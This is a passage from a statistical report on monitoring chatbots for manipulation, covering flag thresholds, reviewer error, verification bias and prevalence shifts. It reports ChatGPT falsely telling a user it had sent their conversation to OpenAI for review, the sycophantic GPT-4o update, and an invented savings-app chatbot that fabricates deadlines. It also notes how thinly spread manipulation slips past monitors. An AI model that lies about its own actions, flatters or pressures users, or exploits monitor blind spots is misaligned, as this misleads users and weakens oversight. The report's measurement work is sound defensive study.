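| Flags required | Manipulative conversations caught | Benign conversations flagged | Precision |
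|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.46% | 18% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.015% | 87% |

A monitor that misses 70% of manipulative messages would catch nearly all of the manipulative conversations, and most of its flags would be correct. But this result depends on the monitor's errors being independent. Suppose instead that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of messages in the 1% of benign conversations that are about subjects it handles poorly, and about 0.05% of messages in the rest. The average false-positive rate per message is still 0.1%, but 0.88% of benign conversations now reach three flags, and precision falls from 87% to about 10%.

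Requiring three flags also means missing manipulation that happens only once, such as the savings app's invented deadline. An operator could combine a strict threshold for single messages with a looser one for messages that count towards a total, though each rule adds its own false alarms.

Repeated checks can also let harm through. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot that encourages people to quit smoking. A second model checks each reply for anything that might harm the smoker, and if it flags the reply, the chatbot writes a new one, up to a limit of five attempts. The researchers made this check sensitive and accepted many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a rewrite. They tuned another classifier to raise fewer false alarms, because it identified participants to remove from the data for not taking the conversation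 seriously.

Having the chatbot rewrite a flagged reply works well if the harmful reply was a fluke. If the chatbot manipulates in every attempt and the check has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts gets through. Operators should therefore log rejected attempts, since several rejections in a row are evidence that the manipulation is not a fluke.

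### Adding up weak evidence

Counting flags discards a lot of information, because a message just below the threshold counts for nothing. In principle, a monitor can instead multiply the odds of manipulation by a likelihood ratio for every message. Suppose a mildly loaded message is 1.5 times as probable in a manipulative conversation as in a benign one. Twenty such messages multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that raises the probability of manipulation to 77%.

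However, this result depends heavily on its assumptions. If all 20 messages sound loaded because the user asked for a dramatic tone, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. If they carry only as much information as five independent messages, the probability is under 1%. The 77% also falls to 5% if we count 80 harmless messages from the same conversation, each 0.95 times as probable in a manipulative conversation as in an ordinary one. Whether it should fall depends on how manipulative chatbots behave, because weeks of honest help do not make a chatbot less dangerous if it then applies pressure.

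In practice, an operator would more likely give a language model the whole conversation to weigh. Context helped in Anthropic's tests, where Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one that read each reply together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per query, and the flag rate on live traffic nearly halved. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two systems protected different Claude models and testers found only two weaknesses in the second system.

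History can also bias a judge. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had GPT-5-mini rate whether each chatbot reply improved or worsened a simulated user's situation. The researchers gave it a description of the scenario but withheld the earlier replies, because those might influence its rating of the current one. That is sensible for grading single replies, but earlier replies are legitimate evidence for a monitor of whole conversations. Even so, the same influence could make the monitor's false alarms cluster. A judge that misreads one blunt remark as cruel may then read ordinary sympathy as part of a pattern.

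OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the most extensive work on accumulating evidence in a deployed chatbot. That work concerns suicide, self-harm and violence against others, not manipulation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request that would seem harmless on its own. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

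In difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others when the risk emerged within one long conversation. When it emerged across several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is mildly reassuring about overreaction, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because a harmful overreaction in one chat out of a thousand would hardly affect average preferences.

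The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could do more damage than an error about one message, because it would carry over into the user's later conversations and make them all look more suspicious. A manipulation monitor with a memory would have the same weakness, and its operator would also have to keep sensitive user information for longer.

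Researchers can test whether a monitor combines evidence by presenting the same warning signs either close together or far apart. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses this design for mental health risks, with cues of three strengths and control conversations. A similar test for manipulation could spread five mild appeals to guilt over 50 messages in one version and put them in consecutive messages in another. If the monitor caught only the second version, it would be responding to how concentrated the appeals were. The benign controls would need to be equally long, or the monitor could score well just by flagging long conversations.

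### One very long conversation

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it repeatedly told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, although it had no ability to do so.

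Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on them. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and released them publicly. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. They flagged more than 85% of the messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

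Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Adler's criticism is strong for this conversation, because nearly every message raised a flag and even a simple method would have shown that something was wrong. Brooks also contacted customer support himself and received mostly generic advice.

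But we can't estimate a false-positive rate from one known harmful case. Adler chose the exchange because he already knew how it had ended, and ChatGPT may have been just as agreeable with people planning a wedding or writing a novel. Suppose the operator flags every long conversation in which at least 85% of messages show unwavering agreement. If one in a thousand long conversations is harmful, and the rule catches all of those but also flags one in a hundred benign ones, only about 9% of the flags will be correct. Running the same classifiers on a random sample of long conversations would show how unusual 85% is.

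The percentages also describe the whole exchange, which was available only after the harm was done. To help Brooks, a monitor would have had to flag the conversation in the first days, when there were far fewer messages to analyze and his belief in the discovery was still forming.

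## How can errors be measured on live traffic?

To measure how often a monitor is wrong on live traffic, an operator needs people to judge a random sample of conversations, including ones the monitor didn't flag. Reviewing a few hundred flagged conversations gives a usable estimate of precision. Estimating sensitivity takes far more reviews, because the misses are scattered among a huge number of benign conversations, and reviewers' mistakes can easily outnumber the misses.

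### Checking the flags

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations in a month and flags 10,000. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flags and judge 30 to be manipulative. The estimated precision is 6%, or roughly 600 correct flags for the month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 8%. In an earlier example, adding a caution to flagged replies broke even at a precision of 4.8%. That is inside the interval, so the sample is too small to show whether cautions are worthwhile. If reviewers read 2,000 flags and again found 6% correct, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 7%, just enough to show that they are.

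The sample of flags that reviewers check has to be random. If they start with flagged conversations that users complained about, they will probably find a higher rate of manipulation than there is among all flagged conversations. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, whose predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines which patients get the definitive check, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient.

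### Verification bias

If reviewers read only the conversations that the monitor flags, they never see the manipulation it misses. If the operator calculates sensitivity from their verdicts, it will therefore appear to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises whenever a test's result affects who gets the definitive check.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A clinic scans 500 people for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

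That figure is far too high, because the biopsies covered three quarters of the abnormal scans but only a tenth of the normal ones. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983 that scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. If 50 of the 75 people biopsied after an abnormal scan had cancer, about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans probably did. If five of the 40 people biopsied after a normal scan had cancer, about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans did. The scan therefore caught 67 of about 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The correction also raises the estimated specificity from 58% to 91%.

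The correction assumes that within each group, the people who had a biopsy are typical of those who didn't. It also becomes unstable when the checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none.

Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study of 435 women that found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have cut that figure to 70%. A heart disease study of 14,273 patients found 32 misses, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have moved its sensitivity of 65% by only three points. The stability of the estimate depends on how many misses the checks find, and a good monitor leaves few to find.

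### When reviewers find nothing

To estimate the monitor's sensitivity, reviewers also have to read some of the 990,000 conversations it didn't flag. Suppose they read a random 3,000 and find no manipulation. It would be unsafe to conclude from 0.3% of the unflagged traffic that the monitor missed nothing, even though zero is the best single estimate of the number of misses.

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no manipulation in a random sample of n unflagged conversations, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of unflagged conversations that are manipulative is below 3/n. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

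For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%, or up to 990 misses in the month. With 600 correct flags, sensitivity could be as low as 600/(600 + 990), or about 38%, and as high as 100%. Each manipulative conversation found in the sample would represent 330 in the traffic, so finding one would lower the best estimate of sensitivity from 100% to 65%, and finding two would lower it to 48%.

Larger samples improve the sensitivity estimate slowly. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 45,000 unflagged conversations and find no manipulation in any of them. At two minutes per conversation, this would take almost 1,500 hours.

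### Sampling near the threshold

If the monitor works well, most of the harmful conversations it misses should score a little below the threshold. Reviewers can find more of them by reading more conversations from that range, a method called stratified sampling. To keep the estimated miss rate unbiased, the operator then weights each reviewed conversation by one divided by its chance of selection.

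The next table splits the same 3,000 readings between the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and the rest.

| Score | Conversations | Read | Each reading stands for | Manipulative | Estimated misses | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 210 to 430 |
| Lower | 970,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2,910 |

If lower-scoring conversations contain almost no manipulation, the monitor missed about 300 cases. Its sensitivity is then about 67%, with a range of 58% to 74%. The range from simple random sampling is far wider, at 38% to 100%. Developers can also study the 30 misses to improve the monitor.

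But the narrow range depends on that assumption. Reviewers read only 1,000 of the lower-scoring conversations and found no manipulation, so by the rule of three as many as 2,910 misses could remain there, and sensitivity could be as low as about 16%. The guarantee is weaker than before, even though the estimate looks more precise. A single manipulative conversation among those 1,000 would have counted as 970 misses and cut the estimated sensitivity from 67% to 32%.

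The method therefore works worst for manipulation that the monitor doesn't detect, such as gentle pressure spread over fifty messages. These conversations get low scores, so reviewers are unlikely to read them. An operator can reduce the problem by also sampling heavily from conversations that a different kind of monitor flags or that users complained about. The operator also has to record every conversation's chance of selection and keep it above zero. Weighting can't correct for conversations that were never eligible for sampling, such as those users have deleted.

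### Planted cases and silent trials

Operators can measure a monitor's sensitivity without searching for rare misses by planting known manipulative conversations in the traffic. If an operator plants 200 and the monitor flags 180, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Planting also tests the whole system, including whether conversations reach the monitor and whether reviewers confirm its flags.

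The result is informative only to the extent that the planted cases are realistic. Cases that a language model wrote on request have the same weaknesses as a synthetic benchmark. Real conversations from earlier reviews are more natural, but a monitor already caught most of them, so they are probably easier to catch than average. Planted cases are best for noticing a fault. If the share caught drops from 90% to 60% overnight, something has broken, even if the true sensitivity is unknown.

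*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the picture learns at once that it was a test, and a screener whose monthly score is too low has to retrain.

The operator can also run a silent trial, in which the monitor scores live traffic but the operator does nothing to the conversations it flags. Reviewers can then measure precision, and the operator can adjust the threshold before a false alarm keeps an honest answer from a user. The operator can also see what users do after a flagged reply. In the savings app, for example, the operator could check how many customers moved money after reading about a false deadline.

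A silent trial doesn't make missed cases easier to find, so it still needs a sample of unflagged conversations. It also leaves users unprotected, so the operator should decide beforehand how serious a case must be for staff to step in. The results may change once the monitor starts acting, because blocking a reply changes the rest of the conversation, and a company whose chatbot invents deadlines may reword them after its first warning.

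### Do reviewers agree with one another?

All these estimates treat reviewers' verdicts as the truth, but reviewers can disagree even where one might expect shared professional standards. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair.

Even the clinicians' agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they gave each answer. Two people who each approve half of all replies at random will agree 50% of the time. If each approves 80% at random, they will agree 68% of the time, which is not far below the clinicians' figure. Chance agreement is even higher when one verdict is rare. Two reviewers who each call a random 1% of conversations manipulative will agree on about 98% of them.

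Researchers often report kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Srivastav and colleagues calculated it for three annotators who each judged 40 replies in every category of hidden intention.

| Category | Kappa | Majority matched the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented consensus | 0.97 | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.93 | 90% |
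| Product promotion | 0.83 | 95% |
| Mirroring the user's beliefs | 0.76 | 97.5% |
| Strategic vagueness | 0.59 | 100% |
| Insecure code | 0.47 | 87.5% |

Annotator agreement and accuracy don't always go together. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about emotional manipulation, yet their majority view contradicted the intended label for four of the 40 replies. They often disagreed about strategic vagueness, but their majority view matched the intended label every time.

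These figures are probably higher than an operator should expect, because the test cases were unusually clear-cut and the annotators were AI security researchers, two of whom also wrote the paper. In MentalManip, which uses film dialogues where manipulation is less blatant, all three labellers agreed on only 73% of the dialogues. None of these figures comes from a random sample of live conversations. Most live conversations are plainly benign, and the few doubtful ones may be harder to judge than anything in a test set.

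### Small errors, large distortions

Reviewers' mistakes have little effect on an estimate of precision but can badly distort an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 flags are correct and that the monitor missed 300 manipulative conversations, so its true sensitivity is 67%. Suppose also that reviewers recognise all the manipulation they read but mistake a small share of benign conversations for manipulative ones. The table shows what they would report on average from random samples.

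| Benign conversations misjudged | Measured precision | Estimated misses | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 300 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 1,290 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 5,250 | 11% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 10,200 | 6% |

If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of benign conversations manipulative, a sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would yield about 15 of these errors and one real miss. Each sampled conversation represents 330 unflagged ones, so the operator would conclude that its monitor misses nearly nine tenths of all manipulation. That error rate is very low by most standards, and the clinicians' disagreements suggest that few reviewers could achieve it on borderline cases.

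The earlier correction for a classifier's errors also works for reviewers, but here it would require knowing their false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It is more practical to have a second reviewer reread the 16 or so suspicious conversations, which takes half an hour. The second reviewer would catch almost all of the 15 mistakes if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but would miss most of them if both reviewers misread blunt medical advice as an appeal to fear.

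Reviewers can also overlook manipulation. If they miss 30% of the manipulative conversations they review and find none in 3,000 conversations, the monitor could plausibly have missed up to about 1,400 cases instead of 990, and its lowest plausible sensitivity falls from 38% to 30%.

### Looking for something rare

A miss rate of 30% is realistic for some tasks in which people look for rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues later found it in searches for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays.

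*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things, d′, didn't change significantly. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Over half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

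Few of those experiments used targets rarer than 1%, but a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item included some. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reading transcripts works similarly, reviewers could become good at noticing common forms of manipulation, such as false urgency, and still miss rare ones.

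### Judgements that widen

Other experiments found the opposite error. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which people judged one item at a time. In the first, 21 students decided whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of a blue–purple scale fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

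The last study's task is the most similar to reviewing transcripts. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments, as an ethics board would. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. Students who saw a steady share of unethical proposals did not become more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

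In the dot studies, the shift appeared even when researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to stay consistent. A $10 bonus for the most consistent participants reduced the shift but didn't remove it.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that rare targets make people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others largely because of whether people are told if they were right. In a preregistered study, they analysed 51 people who judged blue and purple dots both with and without this feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback counted more shades as blue, as in the 2018 study. With feedback after every dot, they counted fewer shades as blue and missed more blue dots. Their d′ hardly changed in either case.

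A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that the widening disappeared when people had done the feedback version first. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* also replicated the colour result in two experiments. But Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which the effect appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and a 2022 study by Levari in which it shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples.

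### Does this apply to reading transcripts?

Reviewers of flagged conversations work in conditions much like those of the ethics study. Only about 6% of the flags in the main example are correct, most of the others are ambiguous by design, and reviewers can't find out right away whether a verdict was right. After hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer is therefore at real risk of widening the definition of manipulation to include pushy but honest recommendations. Measured precision would then rise even though the monitor hadn't improved.

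Reading a long unflagged conversation is more like visual search. The reviewer has to notice one manipulative message among a hundred ordinary ones, and may start to skim because the last 500 conversations contained none. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer's attention seems at least as likely to wander after hours of reading ordinary conversations.

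The comparison has weaknesses. The proposals in the ethics study averaged 25 words, and the participants were students who had no rulebook and finished in one session. A trained reviewer with a written policy and several minutes per conversation might do better, or might do worse after a year in the job. The experiments give good reason to expect errors in both directions, but they don't show how large those errors will be, and an operator can't assume that they cancel out.

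A language model that judges each conversation separately has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't drift in this way. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it favoured the common category, the opposite of the human shift. But that network learned from the changing sequence, so the result is weak evidence about a prompted judge. It is more relevant to a classifier that an operator keeps retraining on recent traffic.

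### Helping reviewers stay accurate

The most familiar remedy is to have two people read each conversation. This filters out careless false positives, as in the example of the 15 mistakes, but evidence is mixed on whether it prevents misses. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having pairs of people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

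Becker and colleagues spread the frequent targets through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Students found a larger share of the Ts in these displays when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether all or half of the added displays contained a T. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

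The benefit depended on similarity, though. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, adding displays that mostly contained Ts did little to help them find Os. Conversations with false deadlines might therefore not help reviewers notice guilt-tripping, so a queue needs known examples of every kind of manipulation the operator cares about. It also needs many of them, because unflagged conversations contain almost no manipulation to begin with. In the first experiment, targets already appeared in 10% of displays before 50 extra displays with a T raised the overall share to 25%.

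Telling reviewers after every conversation whether they were correct should discourage them from widening their definition of manipulation, but Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that it would also make them miss more cases. The operator could plant known hard negatives as well as known positives, and track the error rate on each. It would have to remove all the planted conversations before calculating precision or sensitivity.

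Written criteria might keep reviewers' judgments more stable than asking them to be consistent, which failed in the experiments with dots. A useful rule would say, for instance, that a deadline counts as manipulation only if it is false, and would give examples of what counts and what doesn't. Levari's later finding suggests that reviewers should also keep seeing clear, severe examples. None of these experiments tested detailed criteria, so an operator should measure drift by mixing in conversations that the same reviewers judged months earlier and counting how many verdicts change.

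The criteria also change. OpenAI uses detailed guides to define worrying conversations, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as it refines its tools. Judging the same stored sample under the old and new guides would show how much of a change in the results comes from the new wording.

### Reading private conversations

To measure sensitivity, reviewers have to read the conversations of people nobody suspects. Of the 3,000 unflagged conversations in the main example, perhaps one contains manipulation, and the users in the other 2,999 lose some privacy to help measure the monitor. Many of them will have written about illness, debt or a failing marriage. The operator also has to keep samples of private conversations for longer to check whether reviewers' judgments drift over time.

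Operators can read less of users' conversations in several ways, but each weakens the estimate. They could use only conversations that users submit as feedback, but those users are unlikely to be typical, and someone who never noticed the manipulation has no reason to complain. Removing names and places protects users somewhat, but it may remove facts needed to check whether a claim was true. Operators could read only a model's summaries, as Anthropic's researchers did, but these aren't always faithful.

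A stronger automated judge can reduce the amount of human review without eliminating it. Suppose a slow, accurate judge checks 100,000 random unflagged conversations. If the monitor missed 300 cases in the month, about 30 of them will be in this sample. The judge flags 1,000 conversations, including 24 of the 30, and reviewers read only those 1,000 and confirm the 24. Each confirmed case represents 9.9 unflagged conversations, so the estimate is about 240 misses, with a range of roughly 150 to 350. Reviewers read a third as many conversations as before and get a much narrower interval.

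The estimate is too low because it leaves out the six cases that the judge missed. As a result, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 72% instead of 67%. If the judge and the monitor tended to miss the same cases, the error could be far larger, and people would discover it only by reading conversations that both had passed.

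## What happens when the prevalence changes?

The error rates an operator measured for its monitor in March may not apply in June. By then the chatbot may have a new version, people may be asking it about different things, and manipulation may be several times as common. The flag rate is a poor early warning of rising manipulation because it barely changes when rare manipulation doubles, and it also changes for other reasons. Statistical methods can estimate the new prevalence from the monitor's scores alone, but only if manipulative and benign conversations still look as they did before.

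### What makes manipulation more or less common

Several things can change the prevalence, some of them overnight:

- A new model version affects every user at once. When one ChatGPT model replaced another, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that violations of OpenAI's emotional-reliance rules became about 2.5 times as common.
- A changed system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model, can do the same within one app. The company behind the savings app could add a line telling the chatbot to create urgency.
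- New users bring new topics. Suppose moderate or severe disempowerment potential appears in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others. If relationships grow from 5% to 10% of the traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7%, even though the model is the same.
- Outside events change what people need. A bank failure could bring thousands of frightened savers to the app in a day, and a chatbot that exploits fear would have more of it to exploit.
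- Training on flagged conversations can remove the behaviour, or only the part of it that the monitor detects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Not all of that is manipulation, but the episode is a well-documented case of a model's behaviour changing for many people at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

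The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

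The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI made its first fix late that night, more than three days after the rollout began, by changing the system prompt. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the rollout began.

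That is fairly quick, but expecting the same for manipulation would be risky. Users can recognise excessive flattery, whereas someone who believes a false deadline sees no reason to complain. Approval ratings could even be higher for manipulative conversations. Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's feedback data that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

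Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update. A weekly average would have hidden much of the change anyway, because the new version didn't reach all users until the Friday. Operators should therefore calculate rates for each model version and system prompt, as well as for each week.

### Why the flag rate is a poor alarm

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.1% of conversations are manipulative. It flags 1.08% of the traffic, and about 93% of those flags are false. If the share of manipulative conversations doubles, the flag rate rises only to 1.16%. The table compares this with two other changes.

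| What happened | True prevalence | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 1.08% | 7.4% |
| Manipulation doubles and looks the same | 0.2% | 1.16% | 13.8% |
| The false-positive rate rises to 1.08% | 0.1% | 1.16% | 6.9% |
| Manipulation doubles, but the monitor misses all the new cases | 0.2% | 1.08% | 7.4% |

For a large operator, the main difficulty is working out what caused a rise in flags, not ruling out chance. In a million conversations, a doubling of manipulation adds about 800 flags, several times more than random variation would produce. But other changes in traffic can also add flags. In the last days of the British tax year, for example, the savings app would send many customers messages about a real deadline. If the monitor wrongly flagged a few of those messages as false urgency, the flag rate would rise just as it would if manipulation had doubled.

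Reviewers can tell these two cases apart with fairly little work. In a random sample of 500 flags, they would find about 37 correct ones at the starting point, 69 if manipulation had doubled, and 34 if only false alarms had increased. The share of traffic that the monitor correctly flags, which is the flag rate multiplied by the precision, is a much better basis for an alarm than the flag rate alone. It doubles from 0.08% to 0.16% in the second row and stays at 0.08% in the third.

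It doesn't help with the last row, where neither the flag rate nor the precision changes. Only searching unflagged conversations could reveal that increase.

A strict threshold makes the flag rate more informative about prevalence, because false alarms no longer dominate it. For the monitor with a d′ of 3, the strictest of the optimal thresholds produced 211 correct flags and 72 false alarms per million conversations. If manipulation doubled, total flags would rise from 283 to 494 per million, an increase of about three quarters.

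Breaking the flag rate down by app also helps. Suppose an app with 1,000 of the million conversations starts manipulating half of its customers. The overall flag rate rises from 1.08% to 1.12%, a change that would be easy to miss, but the app's own flag rate rises from about 1% to 40%.

### Estimating the new prevalence from the scores

Estimating the new prevalence directly from the monitor's output would save time spent checking flags by hand. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains when this is possible. In its example, a hospital trains a classifier in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the same classifier finds pneumonia in 5% of patients. If the disease has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray, the hospital can work out the true rate without new diagnoses.

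Under label shift, the share of each class changes but the distribution of examples within each class doesn't. For example, the proportion of sick patients may change while the range of X-rays among the sick and among the healthy stays the same. For a manipulation monitor, this means the scores of manipulative conversations keep the same distribution, and so do the scores of benign ones. At any given threshold, sensitivity and the false-positive rate therefore don't change. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, the proportions of a classifier's verdicts change if and only if the prevalence does, as long as the verdicts carry some information about the truth.

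The simplest method uses only the flag rate. With two categories, it is the Rogan–Gladen correction from earlier in the report. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, describes a second method that uses the scores themselves. The example below divides the same monitor's scores into three bands and assumes that manipulation has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%.

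| Score | Share of manipulative conversations | Share of benign conversations | Count per million before | Count per million now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 0.02% | 600 | 1,000 |
| High | 40% | 0.98% | 10,190 | 10,580 |
| Not flagged | 20% | 99% | 989,210 | 988,420 |

The operator knows the two columns of shares from earlier testing, and it can count the conversations in each band. The flag-rate method gives a prevalence of 0.2% from the new flag rate of 1.158%.

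The method of Saerens and colleagues reaches the same answer by repeated guessing:

1. Start with the old prevalence of 0.1%. At that prevalence, a conversation in the very high band has a 67% chance of being manipulative, one in the high band 3.9%, and an unflagged one 0.02%.
2. Apply these chances to the new counts. They imply 667 + 415 + 200 = 1,282 manipulative conversations, or a prevalence of 0.128%.
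3. Use 0.128% as the new guess and recalculate the chances with Bayes' rule. They rise to 72%, 5.0% and 0.026%, which implies a prevalence of 0.150%.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing. After about ten rounds, it is very close to 0.2%.

The guess keeps rising because there are more high scores than there would be if it were correct. This procedure is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It also updates the probability that each conversation is manipulative, which the operator can use to decide how to handle that conversation.

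Saerens and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial data with equal numbers of two categories, then applied it to data in which one category made up 10%. The EM method estimated that share at 14.7% on average, and the flag-rate method at 18.1%. EM was also closer on two of three medical datasets. But an error of almost five percentage points would make an estimate useless at a prevalence of 0.1%. The researchers measured the classifier's error rates on its training data, which usually makes a classifier look better than it is, so an operator with a separate test set should do better.

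### When the conversations change too

Both methods can give badly wrong estimates if the conversations themselves have changed. Suppose manipulation stays at 0.1% but the tax-year deadlines cause 800 extra false alarms per million conversations. The flag-rate method would estimate the prevalence at 0.2%, twice its true value. The EM estimate would be about 0.11% if the extra false alarms all scored in the high band and 0.28% if they all scored in the very high band.

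The operator can sometimes detect the mistake by checking whether the estimate fits the counts. If the prevalence had risen to 0.28%, about 10,890 conversations would be in the high band, but only 10,190 are. Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general check, which reweights the old labelled data to match the estimated prevalence and compares the result with the new data.

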